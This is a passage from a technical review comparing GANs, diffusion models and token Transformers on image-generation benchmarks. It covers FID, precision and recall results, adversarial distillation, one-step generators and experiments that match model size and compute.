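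The main condition is that the score is accurate. Chen and colleagues assumed this because proving that a neural network will learn the score requires understanding its training, which they considered out of reach. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) notes that the main sampling guarantees still depend on this condition. Accuracy is also measured as an average over the data, which gives little weight to rare pictures, so a network can meet the condition and still be badly wrong about a subject that appears once in 100,000 photographs. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) removes the condition by constructing a score estimate directly from the training data, and gets close to the best possible error rate for data with several modes. But it uses a kernel formula, a kind of weighted average over examples,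 instead of the neural networks that people train in practice.

GANs also have finite-sample guarantees. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) finds similar error rates for the two families, but the GAN results need stronger assumptions, such as data confined to a bounded region with a bounded density. Such bounds generally describe the best solution to the training problem, and diffusion training seems much more likely than GAN training to end up near a common solution. Mirafzali and Marinescu report an experiment in which diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures turned the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, while GANs generally did not.

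## Benchmark results from 2018 to 2026

GANs had the best scores on ImageNet from 2018, when BigGAN appeared, until diffusion models overtook them in 2021. Token Transformers had caught up with diffusion models by 2024. GANs kept improving, and the best GANs of 2026 score better than DiT, the standard diffusion Transformer of 2023, but not as well as the current leaders. For 256 by 256 images, the lowest FID fell from 6.95 for BigGAN-deep to 1.13 for a diffusion model that *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison.

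Small differences between these scores mean little, because implementation details change the FID. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore recomputed their competitors' scores with a single program wherever they could, but later researchers mostly collected published figures. Developers also usually report results at the guidance strength that gives the lowest FID.

### Diffusion against BigGAN

Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that diffusion still lagged behind GANs on ImageNet because GAN researchers had spent years refining their architectures and because GANs could sacrifice variety for realism. They set out to give diffusion both advantages. Changes to the network, including more attention layers and a resizing block from BigGAN, lowered the FID on 128 by 128 images from 13.21 to 10.21. Guidance allowed diffusion models to sacrifice variety for realism too.

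At 256 by 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep had an FID of 6.95, a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. Without guidance, the diffusion model had a worse FID, 10.94, but its recall of 0.63 was more than twice as high. Guidance lowered the FID to 4.59 and raised precision to 0.82, while recall fell to 0.52. The best FID, 3.94, came from using a guided diffusion model to generate images 64 pixels wide and a second diffusion model to enlarge them.

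Heavy truncation does not explain the GAN's low recall, since the figures are for truncation 1.0, the loosest setting Dhariwal and Nichol tried. They also compared random samples from the two models. Individual pictures looked about equally good, but the diffusion model produced kinds of picture missing from the GAN's samples: close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, cheeseburgers from other angles, and a tench without an angler holding it.

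The diffusion model also beat GANs outside ImageNet. On LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by subject, it beat StyleGAN on bedrooms (1.90 against 2.35) and StyleGAN2 on horses (2.57 against 3.84) and cats (5.57 against 7.25). GANs had done especially well on single-subject collections like these. The diffusion model used no guidance on LSUN, but it took 1,000 steps per picture.

Guidance has a scale, $s$, which multiplies the classifier's push at each step. In effect the sampler aims for a distribution proportional to

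$$p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)^{s},$$

so a larger $s$ favours pictures to which the classifier gives a high probability of having the label $y$. Raising $s$ from 1 to 10 moved precision from 0.82 to 0.88 and recall from 0.52 to 0.32. The FID rose from 4.59 to 9.11.

Strong classifier guidance matters more when the diffusion model was trained without class labels. Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to steer such a model toward images of Pembroke Welsh corgis. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier assigned the finished images about a 50% probability of being corgis, but they did not look like corgis. Raising the scale to 10 produced recognizable corgis and lowered the model's FID over all classes from 33.03 to 12.00.

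In the main comparison, BigGAN-deep had higher precision and the diffusion model had higher recall at all four ImageNet sizes, from 64 to 512 pixels. At 128 pixels, truncation raised the GAN's precision above any level the diffusion model reached with guidance. At 256 pixels, the diffusion model with a guidance scale of 10 had slightly higher precision (0.88 against 0.87) and recall (0.32 against 0.28), but its FID at that scale was worse than the GAN's. Diffusion models beat GANs in 2021 on variety and on FID, which combines variety with realism, but the evidence that their individual pictures looked better was much weaker.

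The diffusion model had 554 million parameters and ran 250 times per picture, while BigGAN had 112 million and ran once, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Token Transformers and the cost of the tokenizer

In 2021, models that generated images as sequences of symbols had higher recall but lower precision than GANs. DCTransformer, which predicts images in a compressed code, had a recall of 0.67 at 256 pixels, the highest in Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison, but a precision of only 0.36 and an FID of 36.51. Its images varied widely, but most did not look like photographs.

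The next improvements came from changing the order of prediction. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports an FID of 26.52 for a next-token Transformer using VQGAN tokens and 1,024 passes. MaskGIT, with the same 227 million parameters, scores 6.18 in 8 passes by filling in masked tokens. VAR predicts one scale at a time, and a 310-million-parameter version scores 4.95 without guidance, according to *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). With 2 billion parameters and guidance, VAR reaches 1.92, slightly better than the best-known diffusion Transformers of 2023 and 2024, DiT (2.27) and SiT (2.06).

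Researchers then changed the tokens. MAR (2024) dropped the fixed vocabulary and used a small diffusion network, attached to its Transformer, to sample each token as a set of continuous numbers. Its largest version has an FID of 1.55. *BitDance* (Ai, Han and colleagues, 2026) returned to discrete tokens but with an enormous vocabulary. Its 1-billion-parameter model has an FID of 1.24, the best of any model that generates a picture as a sequence.

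Researchers enlarge the vocabulary because a small one loses detail. Ai and colleagues compared how accurately different autoencoders restore ImageNet photographs. They measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure on which a gain of 3 decibels means half the squared error.

The continuous autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image diffusion model, reached 23.54 decibels. The tokenizer of LlamaGen, a next-token model with 16,384 vocabulary entries, reached 20.65 decibels, or nearly twice the squared error of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Ai and colleagues' tokenizer, which uses tokens of 256 binary values each, reached 25.29 decibels. It stores a 256 by 256 picture in 2,048 bytes, compared with 448 for LlamaGen and 8,192 for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

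Discrete codes can therefore preserve as much of a picture as continuous ones in less space. The older tokenizers lost detail largely because they kept so few bits, but factors other than vocabulary size also mattered. The tokenizer in Infinity, another token model, uses the same grid and 32-bit tokens as one of Ai and colleagues' versions, but restores pictures at 22.70 decibels instead of 24.90.

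A larger vocabulary makes the Transformer's task harder because a standard output layer has a separate set of weights for every possible token. With 32-bit tokens and a width of 1,024 values, the layer would need about 4.4 trillion weights. Predicting each bit separately avoids this but treats the bits as independent. Ai and colleagues found that this reduces image quality.

The solution was to generate the bits by diffusion. A token of $d$ bits is a corner of a $d$-dimensional cube, with every coordinate at 1 or −1. A small denoising network starts with Gaussian noise and uses the Transformer's output to move it towards one of the corners. The program then rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1. Rounding stops small errors from building up along the sequence, a common problem with continuous tokens.

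Unlike MaskGIT, BitDance's diffusion model accounts for how neighbouring tokens depend on each other when it generates a patch of them at once. With 260 million parameters, BitDance scored better than a leading parallel model with 1.4 billion and ran 8.7 times as fast. Small Transformers struggled to learn the largest vocabularies, so larger vocabularies still need larger models. Like MAR, BitDance combines the two families, using a Transformer to predict what comes next and a diffusion model to generate it.

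### GANs after 2021

In 2022, StyleGAN-XL lowered the best GAN FID on ImageNet at 256×256 to 2.30. This was better than every result at that resolution in Dhariwal and Nichol's study and close to DiT's 2.27. StyleGAN-XL had a quarter of DiT's parameters and needed one network pass per image, compared with 500 for DiT. StyleGAN-XL's recall of 0.53 was nearly double BigGAN-deep's, but its precision of 0.78 was lower.

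StyleGAN-XL's FID probably overstates its image quality. Its discriminator uses networks pretrained to classify ImageNet images, and FID is also computed with an ImageNet classifier. Hyun and colleagues warn that this overlap lowers the FID by more than it improves the images. GigaGAN, a 2023 GAN built mainly for text prompts, had an FID of 3.45 on ImageNet with more than three times as many parameters as StyleGAN-XL.

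Both are convolutional networks. Transformers, which drove the progress of diffusion and token models, were hard to use in a GAN because training tended to break down as the networks grew. Two projects published in 2026 overcame this problem in different ways, both starting from the relativistic loss and two gradient penalties of Huang and colleagues.

Hyun and colleagues built GAT, in which the generator and the discriminator are both Transformers and work on the latents of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. One fault they found in the simple version was that the generator's early layers did almost nothing, so removing one hardly changed the picture. To make these layers contribute, they had several intermediate layers produce pictures too, added noise to these, and passed them to the discriminator along with the final picture. Pictures from the earliest layers got the most noise, so the discriminator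 could judge only their coarse layout.

The other fault was that a learning rate suited to one size of network made a larger one diverge. In a layer with normalised inputs, a wider layer changes its output more at each update. Hyun and colleagues therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the width:

$$\eta=\eta_{\text{base}}\,\frac{C_{\text{base}}}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of channels. With these two changes, GAT trained at four sizes without further tuning.

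The largest version, GAT-XL/2, reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through the training set, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.57. StyleGAN-XL did worse on all three measures. Across the four sizes, FID fell with training compute $C_{\text{train}}$ roughly as $C_{\text{train}}^{-0.456}$, so each doubling of compute lowered it by about 27%. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, but it contradicts the common belief that GANs do not benefit from scale as other generators do. Enlarging the discriminator, the generator's only source of information about real images, helped more than enlarging the generator.

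GAT still depends on DINOv2, a large vision network trained earlier by other researchers. During training, GAT's discriminator also learns to reproduce DINOv2's features, and without this the FID was substantially worse.

Lin and colleagues wanted to use the standard diffusion Transformer without such help, and found that ordinary GAN training on it simply diverged. They traced the problem to a gap in the adversarial loss, which determines what pictures the generator should make but not which random input should produce which picture. Countless assignments are equally good, and the generator keeps drifting from one to another. A diffusion or flow model has no such freedom, because its noising procedure fixes the answer. Their adversarial flow models add a term that favours the assignment with the shortest total distance between inputs and outputs:

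$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(z)-z\rVert^2.$$

For this to make sense, the noise $z$ must have the same number of values, $n$, as the latent picture.

In short runs with a small model, the FID stayed above 170 without the new term and fell to about 54 with it. The term also makes the generator more likely to return its input unchanged, so its weight $\lambda$ has to shrink during training. After 100 rounds, a shrinking weight gave an FID of 8.51, compared with 29.4 for a constant weight. The full-sized 28-layer model reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass.

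Lin and colleagues then made the generator deeper by sending the data through the same layers two or four times within a single pass. The FID was 2.08 with an effective 56 layers and 1.94 with 112. The 28-layer model scored 2.11 and 2.02 when it generated images in two and four separate steps, which took about the same amount of computation. Depth seems to limit one-step generators at least as much as the training method does. Because layers can be repeated, the amount of computation in "one pass" can vary widely.

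Their most surprising scores are for models without guidance. The one-step adversarial model has an FID of 3.98, compared with 8.30 for SiT and 9.62 for DiT, which take 250 steps in the same latent space. Lin and colleagues suggest that diffusion training, which prioritizes covering the whole dataset, also produces many images that don't resemble the data, which guidance then has to remove. This fits the theory of likelihood training, which penalizes a model heavily for missing parts of the data but only lightly for generating images outside it. However, two diffusion models with better latent spaces score 1.87 and 1.69 without guidance, so the weakness is not inherent to diffusion.

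The adversarial method still requires a lot of computation and is somewhat difficult to train. It used about 1.9 times as much training computation as AlphaFlow, a one-step flow model, to reach a 15% lower FID. Lin and colleagues also needed several extra techniques, such as resetting the discriminator, to keep the generator's training signal from fading.

### Adversarial distillation

A GAN has to learn which image each noise input should produce and, at the same time, how to generate that image in one pass. A trained diffusion model can supply the pairs of noise and images. *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2024) used such pairs to turn Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a one-step generator, Diffusion2GAN.

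The training data came entirely from a diffusion model, the teacher, and included no real photographs. For each of millions of prompts, it paired the starting noise with the latent image the teacher produced from it in 50 steps. The student, which started as a copy of the teacher's network, learned to turn the noise into the image in one pass. A discriminator, which also started from the teacher's weights, received each image with its prompt and noise and learned to distinguish the student's images from the teacher's.

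Kang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. FIDs on COCO are not comparable with those on ImageNet. When the student only minimised squared error, its FID was 110.55, as expected, since this loss produces blurred averages. A perceptual loss lowered it to 22.95, and larger batches lowered it to 14.72. Adding the discriminator lowered it to 9.45, close to the teacher's 8.74.

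| Model | FID on COCO | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with perceptual loss only | 14.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Student with discriminator | 9.45 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Teacher, 50 steps | 8.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The discriminator made the pictures more realistic without reducing recall. The stored pairs are part of the reason, because a student that produced the same picture for every noise input would have a large perceptual loss. As in Lin and colleagues' work, adversarial training worked better when each input was tied to a particular output.

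The final version of Diffusion2GAN scored 9.29, close to the 9.09 scored by GigaGAN, which was trained from scratch. Both are one-step text-to-image GANs. Diffusion2GAN took 43.6 days of processing on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. InstaFlow, an earlier distilled model without a discriminator, took 183.2 days and scored 13.10. These totals exclude training the teacher diffusion model, which took much more processing. GigaGAN needed no teacher, while Diffusion2GAN's short training time depends on a diffusion model that has already been trained.

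Distillation reduced the variety of the pictures. When Kang and colleagues applied the method to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the student matched its teacher's FID (25.49 against 25.56, on a smaller set of captions). But eight pictures made from the same prompt differed from each other by about a fifth less, with an average perceptual distance of 0.268 compared with the teacher's 0.338. SDXL-Turbo, another adversarially distilled model, was lower still at 0.232. People who compared the pictures also preferred the teachers overall.

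Lin and colleagues observe that, on large text-to-image and video tasks, models trained only to follow a diffusion path in fewer steps still tend to produce slightly blurry results. Developers therefore now often finish training fast generators with adversarial training, which uses a discriminator, or with a related method that compares whole distributions.

### One-step models without a discriminator

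By 2026, one-step generators trained from scratch no longer needed a discriminator to get the best scores. MeanFlow (2025) trains a network to jump between distant points on a flow model's path. It achieved an FID of 3.43 in one pass, and an improved version achieved 1.72.

Deng and colleagues abandoned the diffusion path altogether. In their method, called drifting, each training step generates a batch of pictures and works out a small displacement for each. Real pictures attract the generated one, $x$, and other generated pictures repel it:

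$$V(x)=\sum_i a_i\,(y_i^{\text{real}}-x)-\sum_j b_j\,(y_j^{\text{fake}}-x).$$

The weights $a_i$ and $b_j$ each sum to 1 and are largest for the pictures most similar to $x$. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters so that the same noise gives a picture nearer to $x+V(x)$. When generated and real pictures have the same distribution, attraction and repulsion cancel, and the drift stops.

Attraction and repulsion must be balanced. In short runs, the FID was 8.46 when the two forces were equal, 41.05 when attraction was 1.5 times as strong as repulsion, and 177.14 with attraction alone. Like a GAN's discriminator, repulsion pushes the generator away from pictures it makes too often, though this is only part of a discriminator's role. Repulsion follows a fixed formula, so there is no second network to keep balanced with the generator during training.

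The method does need a different kind of second network, an encoder that has already learned to represent images. Deng and colleagues measured similarity in the encoder's features because distances between raw images are a poor guide to whether they show similar things. They could not make drifting work on ImageNet without an encoder. In short runs, changing only the encoder lowered the FID from 11.05 to 3.36. Training their own encoder took 22 hours, compared with 37 for the generator.

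The full model scored 1.54 on latents and 1.61 when it generated pixels directly. The best encoder was trained with ImageNet's class labels, which raises the same concern as StyleGAN-XL's discriminator. The effect was small here, since using an encoder trained without the labels gave 1.72.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, kept Deng and colleagues' generator architecture and encoders but replaced the rule for moving the pictures. Their model, W-Flow, pairs a whole batch of generated pictures with a whole batch of real ones so that the total distance is small and every real picture gets its full share of the matches. A second plan pairs generated pictures with each other. The displacement is the difference between two averages:

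$$V(x)=T_{\text{real}}(x)-T_{\text{fake}}(x),$$

where $T_{\text{real}}(x)$ is the average of the real pictures assigned to $x$, and $T_{\text{fake}}(x)$ is the average of the generated ones. In theory this is zero everywhere only when the two distributions are equal. The drifting rule has no such general guarantee and could stall earlier.

W-Flow's largest version scored 1.29, a record for one-step generation at the time. It also reached drifting's final scores in 384 rounds of training instead of 1,280.

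Han and colleagues also tested whether the two methods lose rare kinds of image. They trained small generators on face images, 95% of people aged 55 to 100 and 5% of children. The drifting model generated almost no children, while W-Flow kept them. The same happened with two small, distant clusters in a set of artificial points.

This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' own evidence. Their ImageNet model has a recall of 0.62, higher than DiT's 0.57, and their drifting generator recovered both of two clusters even when all its output started in one. But losing a group that makes up 5% of the data can lower recall by at most 0.05, so a model can lose many small groups and still have a respectable recall. Mode dropping can evidently occur without a discriminator when the training signal depends mostly on nearby examples.

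### The scores together, and the GAN's lost speed advantage

The table lists scores for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, taken from the developers' publications or the comparisons above. Pass counts include the second network run that most guidance methods require. A dash means that those comparisons do not give the figure.

| System | Year | Kind | Passes | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
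| BigGAN-deep | 2019 | GAN | 1 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Next-token Transformer on VQGAN tokens | 2020 | token | 1,024 | 26.52 | – | – |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, guided | 2021 | diffusion | 250, plus classifier | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| MaskGIT | 2022 | token | 8 | 6.18 | – | – |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | GAN | 1 | 2.30 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2023 | diffusion | 500 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GigaGAN | 2023 | GAN | 1 | 3.45 | – | – |
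| SiT-XL/2 | 2024 | flow | 500 | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| VAR, 2 billion parameters | 2024 | token | 20 | 1.92 | – | – |
| MAR-H | 2024 | Transformer with diffusion | 512 | 1.55 | – | – |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | 2025 | one-step flow | 1 | 3.43 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| DiT on a newer autoencoder (RAE) | 2025 | diffusion | 100 | 1.13 | – | – |
| GAT-XL/2 | 2026 | GAN | 1 | 2.18 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial flow, 28 layers | 2026 | GAN and flow | 1 | 2.38 | – | – |
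| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | 2026 | GAN and flow | 1 | 1.94 | – | – |
| Drifting, pixels | 2026 | one-step, no discriminator | 1 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Drifting, latents | 2026 | one-step, no discriminator | 1 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| W-Flow-XL/2 | 2026 | one-step, no discriminator | 1 | 1.29 | – | – |
| BitDance, 1 billion parameters | 2026 | token with diffusion | – | 1.24 | – | – |

BigGAN-deep still has the highest precision in the table and by far the lowest recall. Every later model with published figures, whatever its type, has a precision between 0.78 and 0.83 and a recall between 0.52 and 0.62. By these measures, the large gap in variety between GANs and diffusion models in 2021 has almost disappeared, mainly because GANs improved.

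The main practical advantage of GANs in 2021 was speed, but it was already shrinking. Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model needed only 25 steps to reach an FID of 5.44, better than BigGAN-deep's. Several methods without a discriminator now also generate an image in one pass, and some score better than GANs. Han and colleagues report that W-Flow is roughly 100 times as fast as multi-step diffusion models with a similar FID.

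Generating an image in a single pass can still take a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues report that StyleGAN-XL needs 1,574 billion operations per image, while their pixel-space drifting model needs 87 billion, one-eighteenth as many. GANs are no longer the only fast image generators, and some are slow compared with newer one-step models.

GANs still have a convenient input. GAT's generator starts from as few as 64 random numbers, whereas a typical latent diffusion model starts from 4,096. Hyun and colleagues show that gradually changing GAT's input turns one picture smoothly into another, which is useful for editing.

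### Pictures of 512 pixels and above

GANs at first handled higher resolutions better than diffusion models did. As image width increased from 128 to 256 and then 512 pixels, BigGAN-deep's FID rose from 6.02 to 6.95 and then 8.43. Dhariwal and Nichol's unguided diffusion model started at a slightly better 5.91 but rose to 10.94 and then 23.24. The diffusion model's precision and recall barely changed, so the FID must have reflected some fault that these measures miss.

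Guidance lowered the FID at 512 pixels to 7.72, slightly better than the GAN's. Generating a 128-pixel image and enlarging it with a second diffusion model lowered the FID much further, to 3.85. This method had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.88 and 0.29 for the GAN. Diffusion's clear win at 512 pixels therefore came from a model that determined the image's content at a quarter of the final width.

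Working in latent space later made such a chain of models less necessary. GAT-XL/2 reached an FID of 4.04 at 512 pixels after only 15 epochs, about the same as its 4.02 at 256 pixels after 20. That nearly equals the 2021 diffusion result while generating each image in one pass instead of 500, though the GAN benefited from five years of progress in autoencoders and architectures.

Large images are hard for token Transformers. At VQGAN's compression rate, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image takes 4,096 tokens, and errors can build up as the model generates them. Ai and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter text-to-image version of BitDance makes images of this size more than 30 times as fast as two earlier next-token models, NextStep-1 and Emu3.5, by generating each patch of tokens at once.

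Distilled GANs are faster than the diffusion models they come from. Kang and colleagues report 0.09 seconds for a 512-pixel picture, against 2.59 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 0.16 seconds for a 1,024-pixel picture, against 5.60 for SDXL. However, they followed GigaGAN's procedure and shrank each 512-pixel picture to 256 pixels before computing the COCO FID, so a lack of real detail beyond 256 pixels would barely affect the score.

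## Experiments that hold size and compute equal

Much of diffusion models' FID lead over GANs in 2021 came from larger networks and longer training. These factors don't explain their lead in variety, which already appears in small and briefly trained diffusion models. A GAN rebuilt with modern components has since come close to diffusion models in both FID and variety, though only on small images. Whether diffusion models or token Transformers rank higher depends on the training budget and on whether one measures realism or fit to the prompt.

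Researchers can match models by number of parameters, training computation, number of training pictures or the computation needed to generate a picture, but matching one often unbalances another. *Know, then Draw* (2026) has unusually tight controls. It compares a model trained by diffusion throughout with models that first learn to predict sequences and later switch to diffusion. All train on the same pictures in the same order, and the finished generators all have about 400 million parameters, but this match doesn't cover the parameters used in the first stage. None of the experiments below compares a GAN, a diffusion model and a token Transformer together, so the evidence comes from comparisons of two families at a time.

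### Diffusion against the GANs of 2019 and 2020

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a BigGAN-deep and a diffusion model, each with 100 million parameters, on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. They did not use truncation, so that the GAN's output would be as varied as possible. They also trained a larger diffusion model.

| Model | Parameters | Training updates | FID | Precision | Recall |
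|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 100 million | 125,000 | 4.06 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Small diffusion model | 100 million | 1.7 million | 6.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Large diffusion model | 270 million | 250,000 | 2.92 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

At equal size, the GAN had better FID and precision, and the diffusion model had much better recall. The larger diffusion model had better FID than the GAN, but its recall was almost the same as the smaller diffusion model's. Model size therefore seems to explain diffusion's lead in FID here, but not its lead in variety.

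The comparison favored diffusion because the GAN's 100 million parameters include the discriminator, which isn't used to generate images, and because the diffusion models ran 250 times per image. Training length was not matched either. The recall figures are on a different scale from most others in the literature. The same two researchers' next paper reports a recall of 0.48 for a BigGAN-deep with the same FID.

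"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis", by Dhariwal and Nichol, includes a table of training compute measured in V100-days. One V100-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. The table below lists the figures for the GANs and for diffusion models that Dhariwal and Nichol stopped early or trained with little compute. A "pair" is a diffusion model that generates a small image and a second diffusion model that enlarges it.

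| Data and picture width | Model | V100-days | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN horses, 256 | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 | 0.48 |
| | Diffusion | 116 | 2.57 | 0.55 |
| LSUN cats, 256 | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 | 0.43 |
| | Diffusion | 92 | 5.57 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 128 | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 0.35 |
| | Guided diffusion | 63 | 5.67 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, 256 | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 0.28 |
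| | Guided diffusion, one model | 393 | 6.49 | 0.50 |
| | Guided diffusion, pair | 126 | 4.93 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 512 | BigGAN-deep | 256–512 | 8.43 | 0.29 |
| | Guided diffusion, pair | 198 | 7.59 | 0.53 |

The horse and cat results are the strongest evidence here that diffusion's advantage did not come only from using more compute. The diffusion models took less compute to train than StyleGAN2 and scored better on both FID and recall. On horses, part of the improvement came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Without dropout, the FID was 2.95, still much better than StyleGAN2's.

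The comparison is less clear-cut on ImageNet at 256 pixels. The diffusion model that reached an FID of 4.59 took 962 V100-days to train, roughly four to eight times the estimated compute for BigGAN-deep. After 500,000 updates, the same model had used about 280 V100-days by a proportional estimate, slightly more than the top of BigGAN-deep's range, and its FID was 7.95, worse than BigGAN-deep's 6.95. Diffusion achieved a better FID than BigGAN-deep within the same compute range only when two diffusion models were used together.

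After 250,000 updates, the single diffusion model still had a poor FID of 12.21, but its recall was already 0.50, compared with 0.28 for BigGAN-deep. Further training improved the FID a great deal but raised recall only to 0.52. This agrees with the small-picture experiment, in which longer training and larger networks made the diffusion models' pictures more like photographs, but the models covered more of the data than the GANs did from early on.

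The compute figures for BigGAN-deep are ranges because its developers published only rough estimates for Google's own processors. Dhariwal and Nichol converted these by counting two days on one of those processors as one day on a V100. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to generate images, which is far higher for the diffusion models.

### Rebuilding StyleGAN2 with modern parts

The diffusion models of 2021 had up-to-date network designs, while the basic building blocks of StyleGAN2 dated from about 2015. Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by rebuilding StyleGAN2 in stages, ending with a GAN called R3GAN. They used FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. The generator and discriminator had at most about 25 million parameters each, and they trained every version until the discriminator had processed 5 million real pictures.

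| Version | Generator parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 24.8 million | 7.52 |
| Stripped of its special features | 18.9 million | 12.46 |
| New loss added | 18.9 million | 11.65 |
| Modern residual blocks added | 23.4 million | 9.95 |
| Wider, redesigned blocks | 23.1 million | 7.05 |

Huang and colleagues removed the network that controls style, the noise injected at each layer, and tricks for keeping training stable and the output varied. The new loss was a relativistic loss with two gradient penalties. The residual blocks add each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. In the last stage, they switched to grouped convolutions, in which each filter takes only some of the channels as input. This required fewer parameters, so they made the layers wider.

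FID fell by 5.4 points between the stripped version and the final one. The new loss accounts for 0.8 points and the architecture for 4.6, although the first architectural step also added a quarter more generator parameters. The loss may have contributed more than 0.8, because it made training stable enough to try the new blocks, and the sequence includes no run of the final network with the old loss. Still, the experiment shows that network design alone can change a GAN's FID by several points at roughly constant size.

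With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the 256-pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that takes 200 passes. On faces at 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 1.95. EDM, a leading diffusion model of 2022, scored 2.39 with 79 passes and more than twice as many parameters as R3GAN's generator. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 and EDM scored 2.23. Unlike StyleGAN-XL, R3GAN used no network pretrained on ImageNet, so such a network could not have made its FID misleadingly low.

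Variety improved too. R3GAN's recall on ImageNet at 64 pixels was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models, all on the later scale. R3GAN closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between BigGAN-deep and those diffusion models. On the 256-pixel faces, its recall was 0.49, up from StyleGAN2's 0.43.

These final scores are a weaker comparison than the staged rebuilding because they compare R3GAN with published results, not with diffusion models trained with the same compute. The amount of compute used for the ImageNet run is also unclear. Huang and colleagues report both one day on 32 processors and about 5,000 processor-hours, but 32 processors running for a day is only 768 processor-hours. Their ImageNet comparison also omits EDM2, which they describe as the strongest diffusion U-Net they know of.

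They also did not test R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 pixels. They found that adding capacity to the layers that handle fine detail always improved the FID but required much more computation, while adding it to the layers that handle coarse layout mostly caused overfitting. GAT later used the same loss at 256 pixels, but with a Transformer, an autoencoder and a large pretrained vision network, so its results cannot show how well R3GAN's simple convolutional design would have worked at that resolution.

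### A small GAN against a large diffusion Transformer

The comparison between StyleGAN-XL and DiT at 256 pixels is less tightly controlled. StyleGAN-XL nearly matches DiT's FID with a quarter of the parameters, but its precision and recall are slightly lower. Its discriminator also uses ImageNet features, which may have lowered its FID more than they improved its images.

StyleGAN-XL's improvement over earlier GANs also appears when those features are replaced. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) rescored several ImageNet generators with six other feature networks. StyleGAN-XL scored well ahead of BigGAN and BigGAN-deep with all six, and 100 people who judged how realistic the pictures looked also placed it well ahead. This supports the claim that GANs improved greatly between 2019 and 2022, but does not show that StyleGAN-XL equals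 DiT.

According to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), GANs typically have 100 to 200 million parameters, diffusion models 400 to 700 million, and Transformers 1 to 4 billion. The diffusion models and Transformers get similar or slightly better scores than the GANs. In one of the review's comparisons, the best diffusion model has 18 times as many parameters as the leading GAN but beats it by only 0.22 FID points.

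Parameter counts like these make GANs look more efficient than they are, because they often leave out the discriminator, which can be much larger than the generator. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has 18 million parameters in the generator and 125 million in the discriminator, whereas R3GAN has about 40 million in the two together. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to computation, since a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights at every point of an image. Developers also choose model sizes for many reasons, so a published diffusion model may be larger than it needed to be to reach its score.

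### The same network in super-resolution

Super-resolution means enlarging a small picture and filling in plausible detail. By 2024, many researchers believed that diffusion models did this better than GANs. In *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Real-ESRGAN, the GAN usually compared with diffusion models, had far fewer parameters and far less training data than those models. By their count, Real-ESRGAN has 17 million parameters, while SUPIR, a leading diffusion system, has 17.8 billion.

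They therefore trained a GAN and a diffusion model on nearly identical U-Nets, with 614 and 631 million parameters respectively. Both learned to enlarge pictures to four times their width and height, using the same 17 million high-quality pictures and the same batch size. They first trained the GAN's generator to minimise the absolute pixel error, then added the discriminator. The diffusion model trained on the usual noise-prediction loss and used 13 steps per picture, since more steps made no visible difference.

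At intervals, human raters compared the latest version of each model with the one before, and training stopped after three comparisons in a row without an improvement. The two models matched in size and data, but the GAN nearly stopped improving after about 40,000 updates in each of its two stages, while the diffusion model needed up to 620,000. A GAN update also has to train the discriminator, so the numbers of updates do not translate directly into computation.

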